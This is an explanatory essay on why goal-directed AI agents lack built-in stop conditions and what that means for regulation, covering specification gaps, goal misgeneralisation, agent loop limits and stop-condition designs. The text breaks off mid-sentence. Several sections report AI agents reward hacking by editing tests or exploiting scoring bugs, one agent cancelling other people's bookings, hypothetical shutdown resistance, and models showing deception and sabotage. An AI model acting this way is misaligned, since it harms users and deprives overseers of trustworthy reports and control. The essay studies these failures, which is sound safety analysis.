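# Regulating advanced AI because goal-directed systems lack built-in stop conditions

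## The argument and the ideas it uses

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, observes the results and chooses again, with limited human involvement. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web and do office work, sometimes for hours without anyone checking on them. Such an agent works toward an objective and won't stop when circumstances change unless something in its objective, training or surroundings makes it stop. Some researchers and campaigners conclude that governments should require advanced systems to be stoppable, and should check that they are. This conclusion rests on a technical claim about how agents behave and a political claim about what developers will do unsupervised, and a person can accept one claim and reject the other.

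### The cauldron

The usual small example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron for him and the broom keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full. Nate Soares used the scene in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017). He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had used the cauldron in an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*.

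A short program would make a broom behave this way. It assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It searches the actions open to the broom, predicts where each would lead, and picks one with a high expected score (perhaps not the highest, since there may be no time to check them all). The score is the broom's *objective*, meaning what people have built, trained or instructed a system to achieve. Formal models represent the objective as a number attached to each outcome, called reward or utility.

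*Expected utility* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

The broom has only two possible outcomes, a full cauldron worth 1 and an unfilled one worth 0, so the sum for each action equals the probability that the cauldron ends up full. The broom ranks its actions by that probability alone.

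Suppose the cauldron already looks full, and the broom puts the probability at 99.9% rather than 100% because the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If another bucket would raise the probability to 99.99%, pouring scores 0.9999 and standing still scores 0.999, so the broom pours, whatever the chance of a flood. In the slides *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares uses the same example and writes out a score closer to what Mickey cares about: the same 1 and 0, then −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, and so on. On that score, the extra bucket gains 0.0009 but loses ten times the chance that it causes a flood, so it is worth pouring only if that chance is below about one in 11,000.

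A *stop condition* is a condition in the objective or the program that makes the system halt without anyone telling it to. Examples are "halt when the water touches the brim" and "halt after forty buckets". Mickey's program has neither, and the broom will not tire of the job. Soares says that people get bored, but a programmer can write a search that never does, and making the search more capable does not change how outcomes are scored.

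An *off switch* is any way for people to halt the system from outside, such as a plug, a button or a spoken "stop". In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom with an axe, but this creates more brooms.

### Thermostats, scripts and agents

Many machines have something like an objective without raising this problem. A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. It has no last step and may run for decades, but it can only switch the heating on or off, so it can't close a window that somebody has left open. A script that renames five hundred files stops after its last line because there is nothing left to execute. If the folder is missing, the script crashes, which also stops it.

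*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that adjusts to obstacles so as to bring about an objective. If a capable broom is fetching water and the door to the well is locked, it looks for a tap, and if the bucket is hidden, it takes a saucepan. Adjusting in this way is most of what makes an agent worth paying for, but it also removes accidental stops, such as the missing bucket that would have ended a script's run.

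Some tasks end by themselves, however persistent the agent. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives backgammon as an example of a task that a reward can define concisely. The reward is zero until the game is over and then a number between −192 and +192, depending on the result. A backgammon program needs no stop condition of its own, because the rules end the game. Filling a cauldron in a real room has no such built-in end, and neither does most of the work that people would like to give to agents.

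The argument doesn't require a goal-directed system to have feelings about its goal. In a footnote to *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024), a philosopher who works on decision theory, says that anyone who objects to saying a machine "wants" something can read it as "acts like it wants". He points to DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which acts like it wants to checkmate its opponent, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.

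### How a language model comes to have an objective

Most AI agents sold today are large language models with software wrapped around them. Their objective comes from several sources rather than from a one-line scoring function.

A developer first trains the model to predict text, then gives it many practice tasks, grades the attempts, and adjusts the model so that behaviour that earned high grades becomes more likely. Thornley summarises the process as automated trial and error on an enormous scale, and adds that the engineers overseeing it have little idea what goes on inside the resulting model. The grades are rewards in the formal sense, but the finished model ordinarily works without receiving them. It keeps tendencies acquired in training, such as continuing to work until the tests pass. Soares expects these tendencies to match the developer's intention closely in situations like the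 training tasks, and to depart from it in some others.

The model then receives standing instructions from the company that deploys the agent and a request from the user. A program feeds these to the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either produces a final response or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the instructions and queries the model again.

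Anthropic documents the same loop in its commercial product Claude with a worked example. A user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. If the user's settings block one of the tool calls, Claude receives a rejection message and typically either replans by trying a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

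A run usually ends when the model judges that the work is done and replies without requesting a tool, even if that judgement is wrong. Bolin notes that this final reply may also be a question for the user. A developer can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. A run can exceed its spending cap because the program checks the cost only after each response arrives. Without limits, the loop continues until Claude finishes on its own. Anthropic considers this fine for well-scoped tasks but says that a prompt like "improve this codebase" can lead to a long run. The user can also interrupt the run.

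Both companies also let users set a more persistent goal. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a command with which the user states a completion condition. After each turn, a second, smaller model classifies the condition as not yet met, met or impossible, and Claude goes back to work if it is not yet met. OpenAI advises Codex users to name one objective and one stopping condition before they start such a run. One sample prompt in Anthropic's *Loop engineering* instructs an agent to check for bug reports every hour and not to stop until it has dealt with every report it found.

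Today's agents have several stop conditions. They halt when the task is finished, when it is impossible, or when the money has run out. None of these conditions halts an agent when a change makes its task a bad idea but leaves it achievable. For example, a limit of forty buckets would halt the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" after forty buckets, whether the floor was dry or under water.

One objection is that language models can interpret instructions as people intend them. A model asked to fill a cauldron would very likely stop at the brim and mention the wet floor. Soares answered this objection in 2017, before such models were widely used. He argues that a system may learn a great deal about human language and concepts as part of its picture of the world without this necessarily changing its objective. The distinction is sound, but it fits the broom better than a language model, because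 the same training shapes both a language model's picture of the world and its tendencies to act. Testing is needed to find out how much of the model's understanding carries over into its behaviour.

### Turing and Wiener

The worry is about as old as electronic computers. Alan Turing touched on it in *Can digital computers think?* (Turing 1951), a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. He supposed that a machine might come to think more intelligently than people do, and said that even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Russell quotes the passage and judges Turing's reliance on the off switch misplaced, because a superintelligent machine would take steps to disable it. That seems a little unfair to Turing, who grants only for the sake of argument that the switch would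 work. In another talk from about the same time, he expected machines to take control at some stage.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised a different concern in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that machines act faster than their operators can work out what they are doing, so a switch that works perfectly may still be useless. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients can have sound muscles and still be unable to stand because they get no feedback about their body's position. Similarly, the people in charge of a fast machine "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener tells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice and his broom, then gives an example closer to the point. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles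 before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The machinery in that factory would have stopped as soon as its owner asked, but the owner asked half a year too late. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

### The argument in numbered form

Put in order, with the political step made explicit, the argument runs like this:

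1. The system pursues the objective it has.
2. That objective omits some circumstances in which the system should stop.
3. In those circumstances, continuing usually scores at least as well as stopping.
4. Developers left to themselves will not reliably supply the missing stop.

Therefore governments have good reason to oversee whether advanced systems can be stopped.

Premise 1 is true of the broom by construction, but it is only a generalisation about language-model agents, which sometimes lose track of the task or give up early. The premise also refers to the objective a system *has*, which may differ from the one its developers meant to give it, because training doesn't guarantee that the two match.

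Premise 2 can hold even if no one was careless. Mickey could add the flood, the funny outcome and the fatal one and still leave things out, because Soares's list ends with "a whole lot more".

Premise 3 includes the word "usually" because an objective can penalize continuing. If the objective subtracts 0.001 for every bucket, carrying an extra bucket that gains 0.0009 lowers the broom's total. The broom therefore stops, even though its objective doesn't mention floods. Whether such penalties work in general is a harder question, but they show that premise 3 describes a common kind of objective rather than all objectives.

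Premise 4 is about companies and their incentives, so the broom example cannot establish it. Its supporters point to competition, among other things. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without further claims. Wiener's bottle factory satisfies the first three premises, but its owner bore the loss himself, and few people would call for regulating bottle factories on that basis. The case for public oversight must add that the harm would fall on others or be too large to repair afterwards, and that officials would do better than the developers would alone.

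### Two versions of the claim

People who make this argument may have either of two claims in mind. The *weak version* is that the system will not stop by itself. The *strong version* is that it will resist people who try to stop it.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support the weak version. It holds even if stopping and continuing score the same, because nothing in the objective then favors stopping. It also holds if the system has an external off switch that works perfectly.

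The strong version needs premise 1 and stricter forms of premises 2 and 3. The circumstances that the objective omits must include the stop request itself, so that the agent gains nothing by complying. Being switched off must score strictly worse than carrying on, as it commonly does when there is work left to do. The agent must also act as though it knows about the switch and be able to affect it, a requirement missing from the numbered list. Thornley illustrates this requirement with two cases. MuZero presumably doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them if it did, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. An imagined agent, Robot, does know and can disable its own switch, so the outcome also depends on Robot's goals. Many goals would give Robot an incentive to stay on.

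Premise 4 plays no part in either claim about behaviour. It comes in afterwards, on the way from behaviour to government.

Neither version implies the other. The bottle factory fits only the weak version. Russell's coffee-fetching robot shows how the strong version can hold without the weak one. It avoids being switched off because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. If its objective included halting once the coffee was delivered, it would stop by itself after each delivery, but it might still disable its off switch before then. A better stop condition may therefore not fix the problem that the strong version describes.

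Public advocates do not always distinguish the two versions. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, relies on the strong version. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that resistance to shutdown is predictable because companies are making their systems more goal-directed and survival is a precondition for achieving almost any goal. The essay concludes that regulation will be necessary because technical fixes may not arrive in time. Even if every step of this argument were mistaken, a regulator would still have the problem of Wiener's factory to address.

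*Shutdown resistance* means continuing after a stop request, or acting to prevent a stop, whatever the cause. It includes both an agent that carries on because the request never reached the model and one that rewrites the script that was about to switch it off. A recorded case is therefore evidence of how an agent behaved, and it supports the strong version's explanation only if somebody has ruled out more ordinary ones.

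The two versions also call for different remedies. If only the weak version holds, a working off switch and an attentive operator are enough, provided the operator learns of the problem in time. If the strong version holds, someone has to test whether the switch works against the agent itself, preferably before the agent is able to resist.

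## Why a written objective leaves out when to stop

According to premise 2, an agent's objective omits some circumstances in which the agent should stop. Such an omission is a *specification gap*, meaning a difference between an objective and what its authors wanted, including in circumstances they did not foresee. Careful drafting closes some gaps, but others remain because the authors cannot measure everything they care about, because something happens that nobody imagined, or because training gives the system a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

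### Variables missing from the objective

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. He argued that the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, which is harmful if people care about one of them. This happens because variables usually compete for resources. If a delivery company tells a scheduling program only to shorten delivery times, the program can use more fuel, wear out vehicles faster and cut drivers' rest without lowering its score.

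An invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows what this has to do with stopping. A newspaper has 100 staff hours a day, and an AI system assigns *x* of them to writing articles and *y* to checking them. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, and the true value of the day's paper is

$$V = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 100$$

The editor tells the system only to raise *x*, which starts at 20.

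| Hours writing (*x*) | Hours checking (*y*) | True value (*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

An extra hour of writing adds about 1/(2√*x*) to the value, and the lost hour of checking removes about 1/(2√*y*). These are equal at *x* = 50, so the system should stop there. But its score is *x*, which keeps rising at the same rate past 50. By *x* = 80 the paper is no better than it was at the start. Moving the last hour from checking to writing lowers the value by 0.95, more than the 0.73 gained by moving the first thirty. An editor who reviewed the system between *x* = 20 and *x* = 50 would have seen the paper improving and might have decided that the objective was fine.

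Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the world's state is a list of *L* attributes, and a person's utility *U* rises with every one of them. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so raising one eventually means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a *proxy* utility *Ũ*, which rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot increases the proxy step by step, and in the long run the proxy approaches its highest achievable value.

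Their first theorem is that if the process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so it would not have settled there.

Hitting the floor may be tolerable, depending on how low the floor is. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pick any level of utility *u*, however bad. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then

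$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\tilde U(t)=\sup \tilde U \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lim_{t\to\infty}U(t)\le u$$

Fully optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to *u* or lower. The theorem also requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible under the constraint or undesirable to the person. This holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as it grows. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

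The newspaper's value cannot fall below 10, because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours checking. The loss could be unlimited only if the objective omitted something that can keep getting worse, such as the paper's liability for libel.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer builds the proxy from revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes this proxy, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens with a proxy built from any other pair of these attributes.

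The theorem holds whatever method the robot uses to optimise, but it assumes that the robot pursues a single, permanently fixed proxy to the limit. A commercial agent with a spending cap would not go that far. If the newspaper's system ran out of money at *x* = 60, it would leave the value at 14.07, very close to the best available. The theorem doesn't show when the decline would happen, and a weak or short-lived optimiser may never reach it. Still, the theorem is a reason to expect the missing stop condition to matter more as systems optimise more thoroughly.

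Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can send the robot a new proxy or an OFF signal at regular intervals. Loss is then no longer guaranteed, but in the worst case the robot does no good before someone has to turn it off, because it might destroy a great deal in its first moments for a tiny gain in the proxy. If the robot wastes nothing and the person builds each proxy from the attributes that matter most at the time, small steps raise utility, provided that the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. This condition is close to Wiener's worry about fast machines. The robot must also not hinder the person's attempts to adjust it, so the scheme fails if the strong version of the claim is true.

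*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related result by Skalse and colleagues. Two reward functions are "unhackable" if an agent can never raise its expected total on one while lowering its expected total on the other. If the agent may adopt any policy, including ones that act partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies.

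Russell's word "often" leaves room for exceptions, and a modest target looks like one. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines an AI that should make 15 widgets rather than as many as it can. It could apparently do this in an ordinary way and leave the rest of the world alone. But suppose its score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets made. The expected score is then

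$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(v-15)^2\right] = -\mathrm{Var}(v) - \left(\mathbb{E}[v]-15\right)^2$$

A factory that makes 14 or 16 widgets with equal chance averages 15 but still scores −1. The AI can raise the score by reducing the variation, for example by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. This would gain at most one point, but the objective has no penalty for these actions, just as the broom's score had no penalty for another bucket.

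### Circumstances that nobody wrote down

The recommender's designers knew about community well-being but could not measure it. Other gaps in an objective concern events that nobody anticipated. Lawyers and economists have long dealt with such gaps, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract.

A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. A *complete contingent contract* would state what the supplier receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can hardly ever write one.

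Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Nobody can think of everything, and thinking, drafting and engineering all cost money. The parties to a contract leave out terms that a court could not verify, and designers leave out qualities that no known method can teach a system to recognise. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties may expect to renegotiate when they know more, and a developer may release a system expecting to revise its rewards later. That developer is relying on being able to interrupt the system to make the revision.

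OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race. The race had a built-in end, but the system could score more points by avoiding it, which the designers had not anticipated.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) sees very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a simulated Go board.

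Contracts work despite being incomplete, because courts and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Once it is in service, somebody puts a vase in its path. If the reward counts only boxes, the robot ignores the vase. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk around it. The contract has an *implied term* against breaking things, and the worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed.

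Implied terms also include stop conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the worker will not feel obliged to finish the job if the employer locks her out. Nobody wrote that into the contract, and she doesn't need a court to tell her. The limit is part of their agreement because their society recognises it.

Ordinary requests also rely on the listener to guess what a reasonable person would mean, or to ask. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) borrow an example from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. In a second essay, *AIs as Modern Genies*, they describe an agent that booked its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. A human assistant would have stopped on learning that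 the class was full. They observe that software usually fails by freezing or crashing, whereas AI agents increasingly fail by continuing to do something nobody wants.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that to supply a machine with implied terms, developers would have to make it predict how a community would judge an action in context and count predicted condemnation against that action. A list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the case. People would not mind a machine breaking a vase to deliver equipment that trauma patients urgently need, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Fines and dismissal are hard to apply to machines, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an artificial counterpart to guilt, a penalty that applies whenever the system predicts that people would judge its action wrongful.

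### Goals learned in training

Even if a written objective has no gaps, a system trained on it may pursue something else. In one such failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal" (Langosco and colleagues, quoted in *The Veto Variable*). "Out-of-distribution" means in conditions unlike those of training.

The classic demonstration, from 2022, used a video game in which an agent had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still ran to the end, as skilfully as before. The reward had been correct, but running to the end had always earned as much of it as going for the coin, so training did not favour either behaviour.

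Language models can make the same mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose answers by their position rather than their content, even though every grade was accurate.

A correctly written stop condition could also fail this way. Suppose Mickey trains a broom to stop when the cauldron is full, but every cauldron in training takes forty buckets. The broom may learn to stop after forty buckets. It would pass every test in the workshop, then flood the floor when given a smaller cauldron.

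More training on the same cauldrons would not help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that training for the best average result on a fixed set of situations can produce goal misgeneralisation, because an average gives little weight to rare cases in which the intended and learned goals differ. The paper instead proposes training to minimise the largest expected shortfall from the best achievable result, which gives those cases more weight. Early results are promising, but the technique cannot yet prevent goal misgeneralisation in all cases.

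*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, describes a July 2026 study of what OpenAI's model o3 had learned to pursue. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, used extra training to give o3 particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then tested how it behaved when human instructions and the grader conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so later in training. This test is less clean than the coin experiment, because a grader is itself an imperfect stand-in for what people want. The difficulty is similar, though, because satisfying the grader and helping the user call for the same behaviour on most training tasks, so a high grade reinforces both.

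### Understanding an intention and acting on it

Language models' skill at interpreting instructions weakens the case for premise 2. When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called for machines that could read a community's norms in 2018, they were describing a research programme. Today anyone can ask a chatbot whether to walk around the vase and get a sensible answer that takes account of trauma patients. The gap should shrink as models improve.

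There is some evidence that this is happening, mostly from studies of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score by a method its designers did not intend, such as editing the tests that check its code. Coding agents tested on the *EvilGenie* benchmark (2025) did this far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell over time on both. Schneier predicts in a follow-up essay, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), that agents will get better at avoiding unwanted readings of a request, just as models have already got better at resisting instructions hidden in the text they process.

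*EvilGenie* leaves open the possibility that the trend reflects reward hacking moving to harder tasks rather than going away. Studies comparing stronger and weaker models have also had mixed results. Rogero cites one that found less reward hacking in more capable models and two that generally found more, though each of those two had an exception for one company's models.

Soares's distinction between what a system understands and what it pursues still applies, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides direct evidence for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught models exploiting bugs in its scoring code. When asked, the same models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want it. METR also tried rewording the prompt, and Rogero reproduces the results. Models reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original wording, and still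 in 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer likely intended, and 70% with two other wordings. These figures are all multiples of five, which suggests a small number of runs, so the differences between them may mean little. But none of the wordings came close to solving the problem.

Those were the models of early 2025. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), published in November, tested recent coding models on problems chosen to be hard. Nearly all of the models tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, even though the researchers had hardened the environment against this. Because the problems were deliberately hard, the finding is weak evidence about everyday coding, but it fits the suspicion that the behaviour has moved to harder tasks. So does Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April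 2026), in which a researcher at the AI safety organisation reports that agents on very difficult, long-running tasks quite commonly cheat and do not make this clear in their output.

Cheating on a test and failing to stop are different failures, and tests that tell an agent to halt measure the second more directly. The two overlap on hard tasks, though. When an agent cannot solve a problem by legitimate means, its user would want it to stop and report the failure, so an agent that takes the answer from somewhere else has also failed to stop.

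METR's models grasped enough of the unstated context of their requests to condemn their own methods, although Schneier and Raghavan write that AI does not yet have this skill. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's terms, developers have made much progress on systems' ability to predict what people would condemn, but less on making them count that prediction against an action. How well a model does in conversation is a poor guide to whether it will act on such predictions. Rogero cites Anthropic experiments in which a model learned to reward hack and then developed other bad behaviour, including deception and sabotage. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

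Premise 2 is true of nearly any request as written, but for a language-model agent it matters only where the model fails to supply the missing limit or to act on it. How often that happens in ordinary work is hard to say, and in July 2026 Schneier and Raghavan knew of no benchmark that measured it. They propose one that would give agents realistic tasks containing a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject, and would weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would run the same model inside different software, because the surrounding program determines which tools the agent has and how freely it can act. They would also mark an agent down for stalling, refusing or asking the user too many questions, since otherwise it could get a perfect score without doing the job.

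## Stop conditions written into the objective

A developer can try to add a stop condition to an objective that lacks one. The simplest way is to give the agent a task that has an end.

### Finishing the job

An agent may keep working after it finishes a task with a clear end point, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of one of its chapters, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. When the tenth seems finished, the agent could have miscounted or its camera could be faulty, so it puts the probability of success slightly below 1. Counting again raises that probability a little, because the agent could replace any paperclip it found missing, while halting doesn't raise it. If ten paperclips score 1, anything else scores 0 and checking carries no penalty, then checking always has higher expected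 utility than halting. Better checks need more cameras and computers, so the agent may go on gathering resources long after it makes the tenth paperclip.

A broom that simply maximises its score keeps pouring for the same reason. One more bucket might raise the probability of a full cauldron from 0.99 to 0.999, and the next might raise it to 0.9999, so the gains shrink but never reach zero.

People stop counting paperclips because they have other things to do. Bostrom's agent has no other goals, and it calculates the value of every further check. Current agents mostly don't work like this. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop. In 13 of them, whether the run continues depends on the model's own output. A reply that requests no tool, for example, can end the run even if the model isn't certain that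 it has finished.

Such an agent can still misjudge whether the job is done. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a *termination miss* as carrying on after producing the final answer, and *premature termination* as stopping before meeting the task's requirements. In an example of premature termination from Wang and colleagues' paper, an agent was supposed to fix a slow phone connection and get its speed to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5, declared the job done, and the program stopped.

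To test how well models track their own progress, Wang and colleagues had customer-service agents end each message with a tag naming the task's current stage. They determined the correct tag separately by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag at 87% to 89% of checkpoints after the work was complete, but at only 6% to 12% while it was under way. After the researchers removed some stray formatting, GPT-6 Astra's tags were right at every checkpoint during the work but at only 48% after completion, and the wrong ones all named an earlier stage. Some of these errors may reflect a different definition of "completed", one that excludes passing a customer on to a human. Even so, a program that relied on these tags to decide when to stop would tend to keep GPT-6 Astra running after it had finished.

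Premature stops look easier to fix. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests a method called evidence-carrying termination, which makes stopping depend on evidence that the task is complete. Starting from unfinished tasks, agents stopped too early in 40 of 66 runs under a comparison method and in none of 66 under the new one. The extra checking cost about a quarter of a cent per run.

Another approach is to choose a stop condition that a program can check. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a blog post about coding agents, Osmani advises users to set goals such as making a web page usable in under one second, rather than vague ones such as "improving user experience". This makes it clear when the agent should stop, but it also reopens the specification gap, because an agent can make a page load faster by deleting most of its content.

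### Deadlines and budgets

A deadline in the objective limits how long an agent has reason to keep checking its work. If the goal is to have ten paperclips on the desk at noon, nothing the agent does after noon can affect its score. A goal of delivering them "as soon as possible" sets no such limit, because the agent can deliver the paperclips quickly and then spend years confirming that it did.

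An objective with a noon deadline still doesn't make the agent halt. All actions score the same after noon, so the agent is indifferent between continuing and stopping. Before noon, the objective doesn't limit how much checking the agent does. To guarantee a halt, the program itself has to end the run, as it does when it enforces limits on steps, time and spending.

Wang and colleagues found default limits of 5 rounds in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, 10 in the home-automation system Home Assistant, 20 in Vercel's AI toolkit and 500 in the coding agent OpenHands. These numbers probably reflect how long each kind of job usually takes. The point at which continuing becomes harmful depends on the individual job, so a default limit can't capture it.

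Limits also fail when developers leave them out or put them in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that searches an agent's source code for loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. In 6,549 projects, the tool flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one project, Bisheng, a loop continues as long as the model's replies include a tool call. Each web search adds text to the message history, and the program sends the longer history back to the model. The code has an exit command, but it exits only a smaller loop inside the main one.

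Those 47 projects are less than 1% of the total. However, Hou and colleagues looked only for faults visible in the code, so they did not count agents that stay within their limits but make no progress.

A limit can also stop a run at a bad moment, such as halfway through moving files from one disk to another. The user then needs to know that the job is unfinished, but the software may not make this clear. In OpenHands, a reply that contains text but no tool request sets the run's status to "finished", even if the agent has stopped in the middle of the task. OpenHands has a separate status for agents that are stuck.

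### Good enough

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any plan whose score meets a threshold. Suppose a broom accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of filling the cauldron. Carrying forty buckets and then stopping gives 0.99, which is enough. This improves on the maximiser, which has to prefer the plan with one more bucket.

But carrying water all night gives 0.9999, which is also above 0.95. The satisficer may choose either the moderate plan or the flood, because its rule doesn't rank plans that pass. Its choice depends on how it searches. If it considers short, simple plans first, it will probably stop after forty buckets. If its search tends to find the highest-scoring plans first, it will behave much like a maximiser. It could even build a second broom that maximises, since that plan would pass too.

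The level of the threshold also matters, because at 0.99999 forty buckets would not be enough and only extreme plans would qualify. A coding agent told to work until all the tests pass has a threshold of this kind, which it can meet by repairing the code or by deleting the tests.

### Charging for side effects

The objective has to penalize the flood to rule it out. A penalty of 0.01 per bucket stops the broom at a probability of 0.99, because one more bucket would gain only 0.009. The penalty also has to be small enough for the broom to start work. Forty buckets incur a total penalty of 0.40, well below the 0.99 they gain. At 0.03 per bucket, the total would be 1.20, and the broom would leave the cauldron empty.

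The penalty applies only to the buckets the broom uses. The broom would lock Mickey out of the workshop if keeping him from tipping the cauldron over raised the probability from 0.99 to 0.995, because locking a door uses no buckets. The designer could add a penalty for locking doors, then one for whatever the broom tries next, but anything missing from the list would still go unpenalized. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same difficulty with proxies.

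A more general penalty would apply to any change the agent makes to the world, whether or not anyone thought of it beforehand. The designer then has to choose what to compare the world with, such as the world as it was when the broom started. But fires burn down and people come and go, and a broom penalized for every difference from the starting state would have a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause.

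The designer can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the broom had done nothing, and penalize the difference. But this also counts the benefits of the job as damage. Mickey can go to bed once the cauldron is full, whereas without the broom he would have spent the night carrying water, so the broom could lower its penalty by keeping him awake. To avoid this, the designer has to specify which consequences of a full cauldron people want, which was the hard part of writing the objective. A penalty of this kind may still be useful for a small job with few consequences, if people can tolerate a cautious agent that sometimes does nothing.

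### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard an agent optimises instead of trying to list everything it might damage. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as the ways people would go about the task, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top portion.

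Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the mathematics. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* among ordinary plans, and let *q* be the portion the agent chooses from, so that *q* = 0.1 means the top 10%. The probability that the quantilizer picks *a* is then

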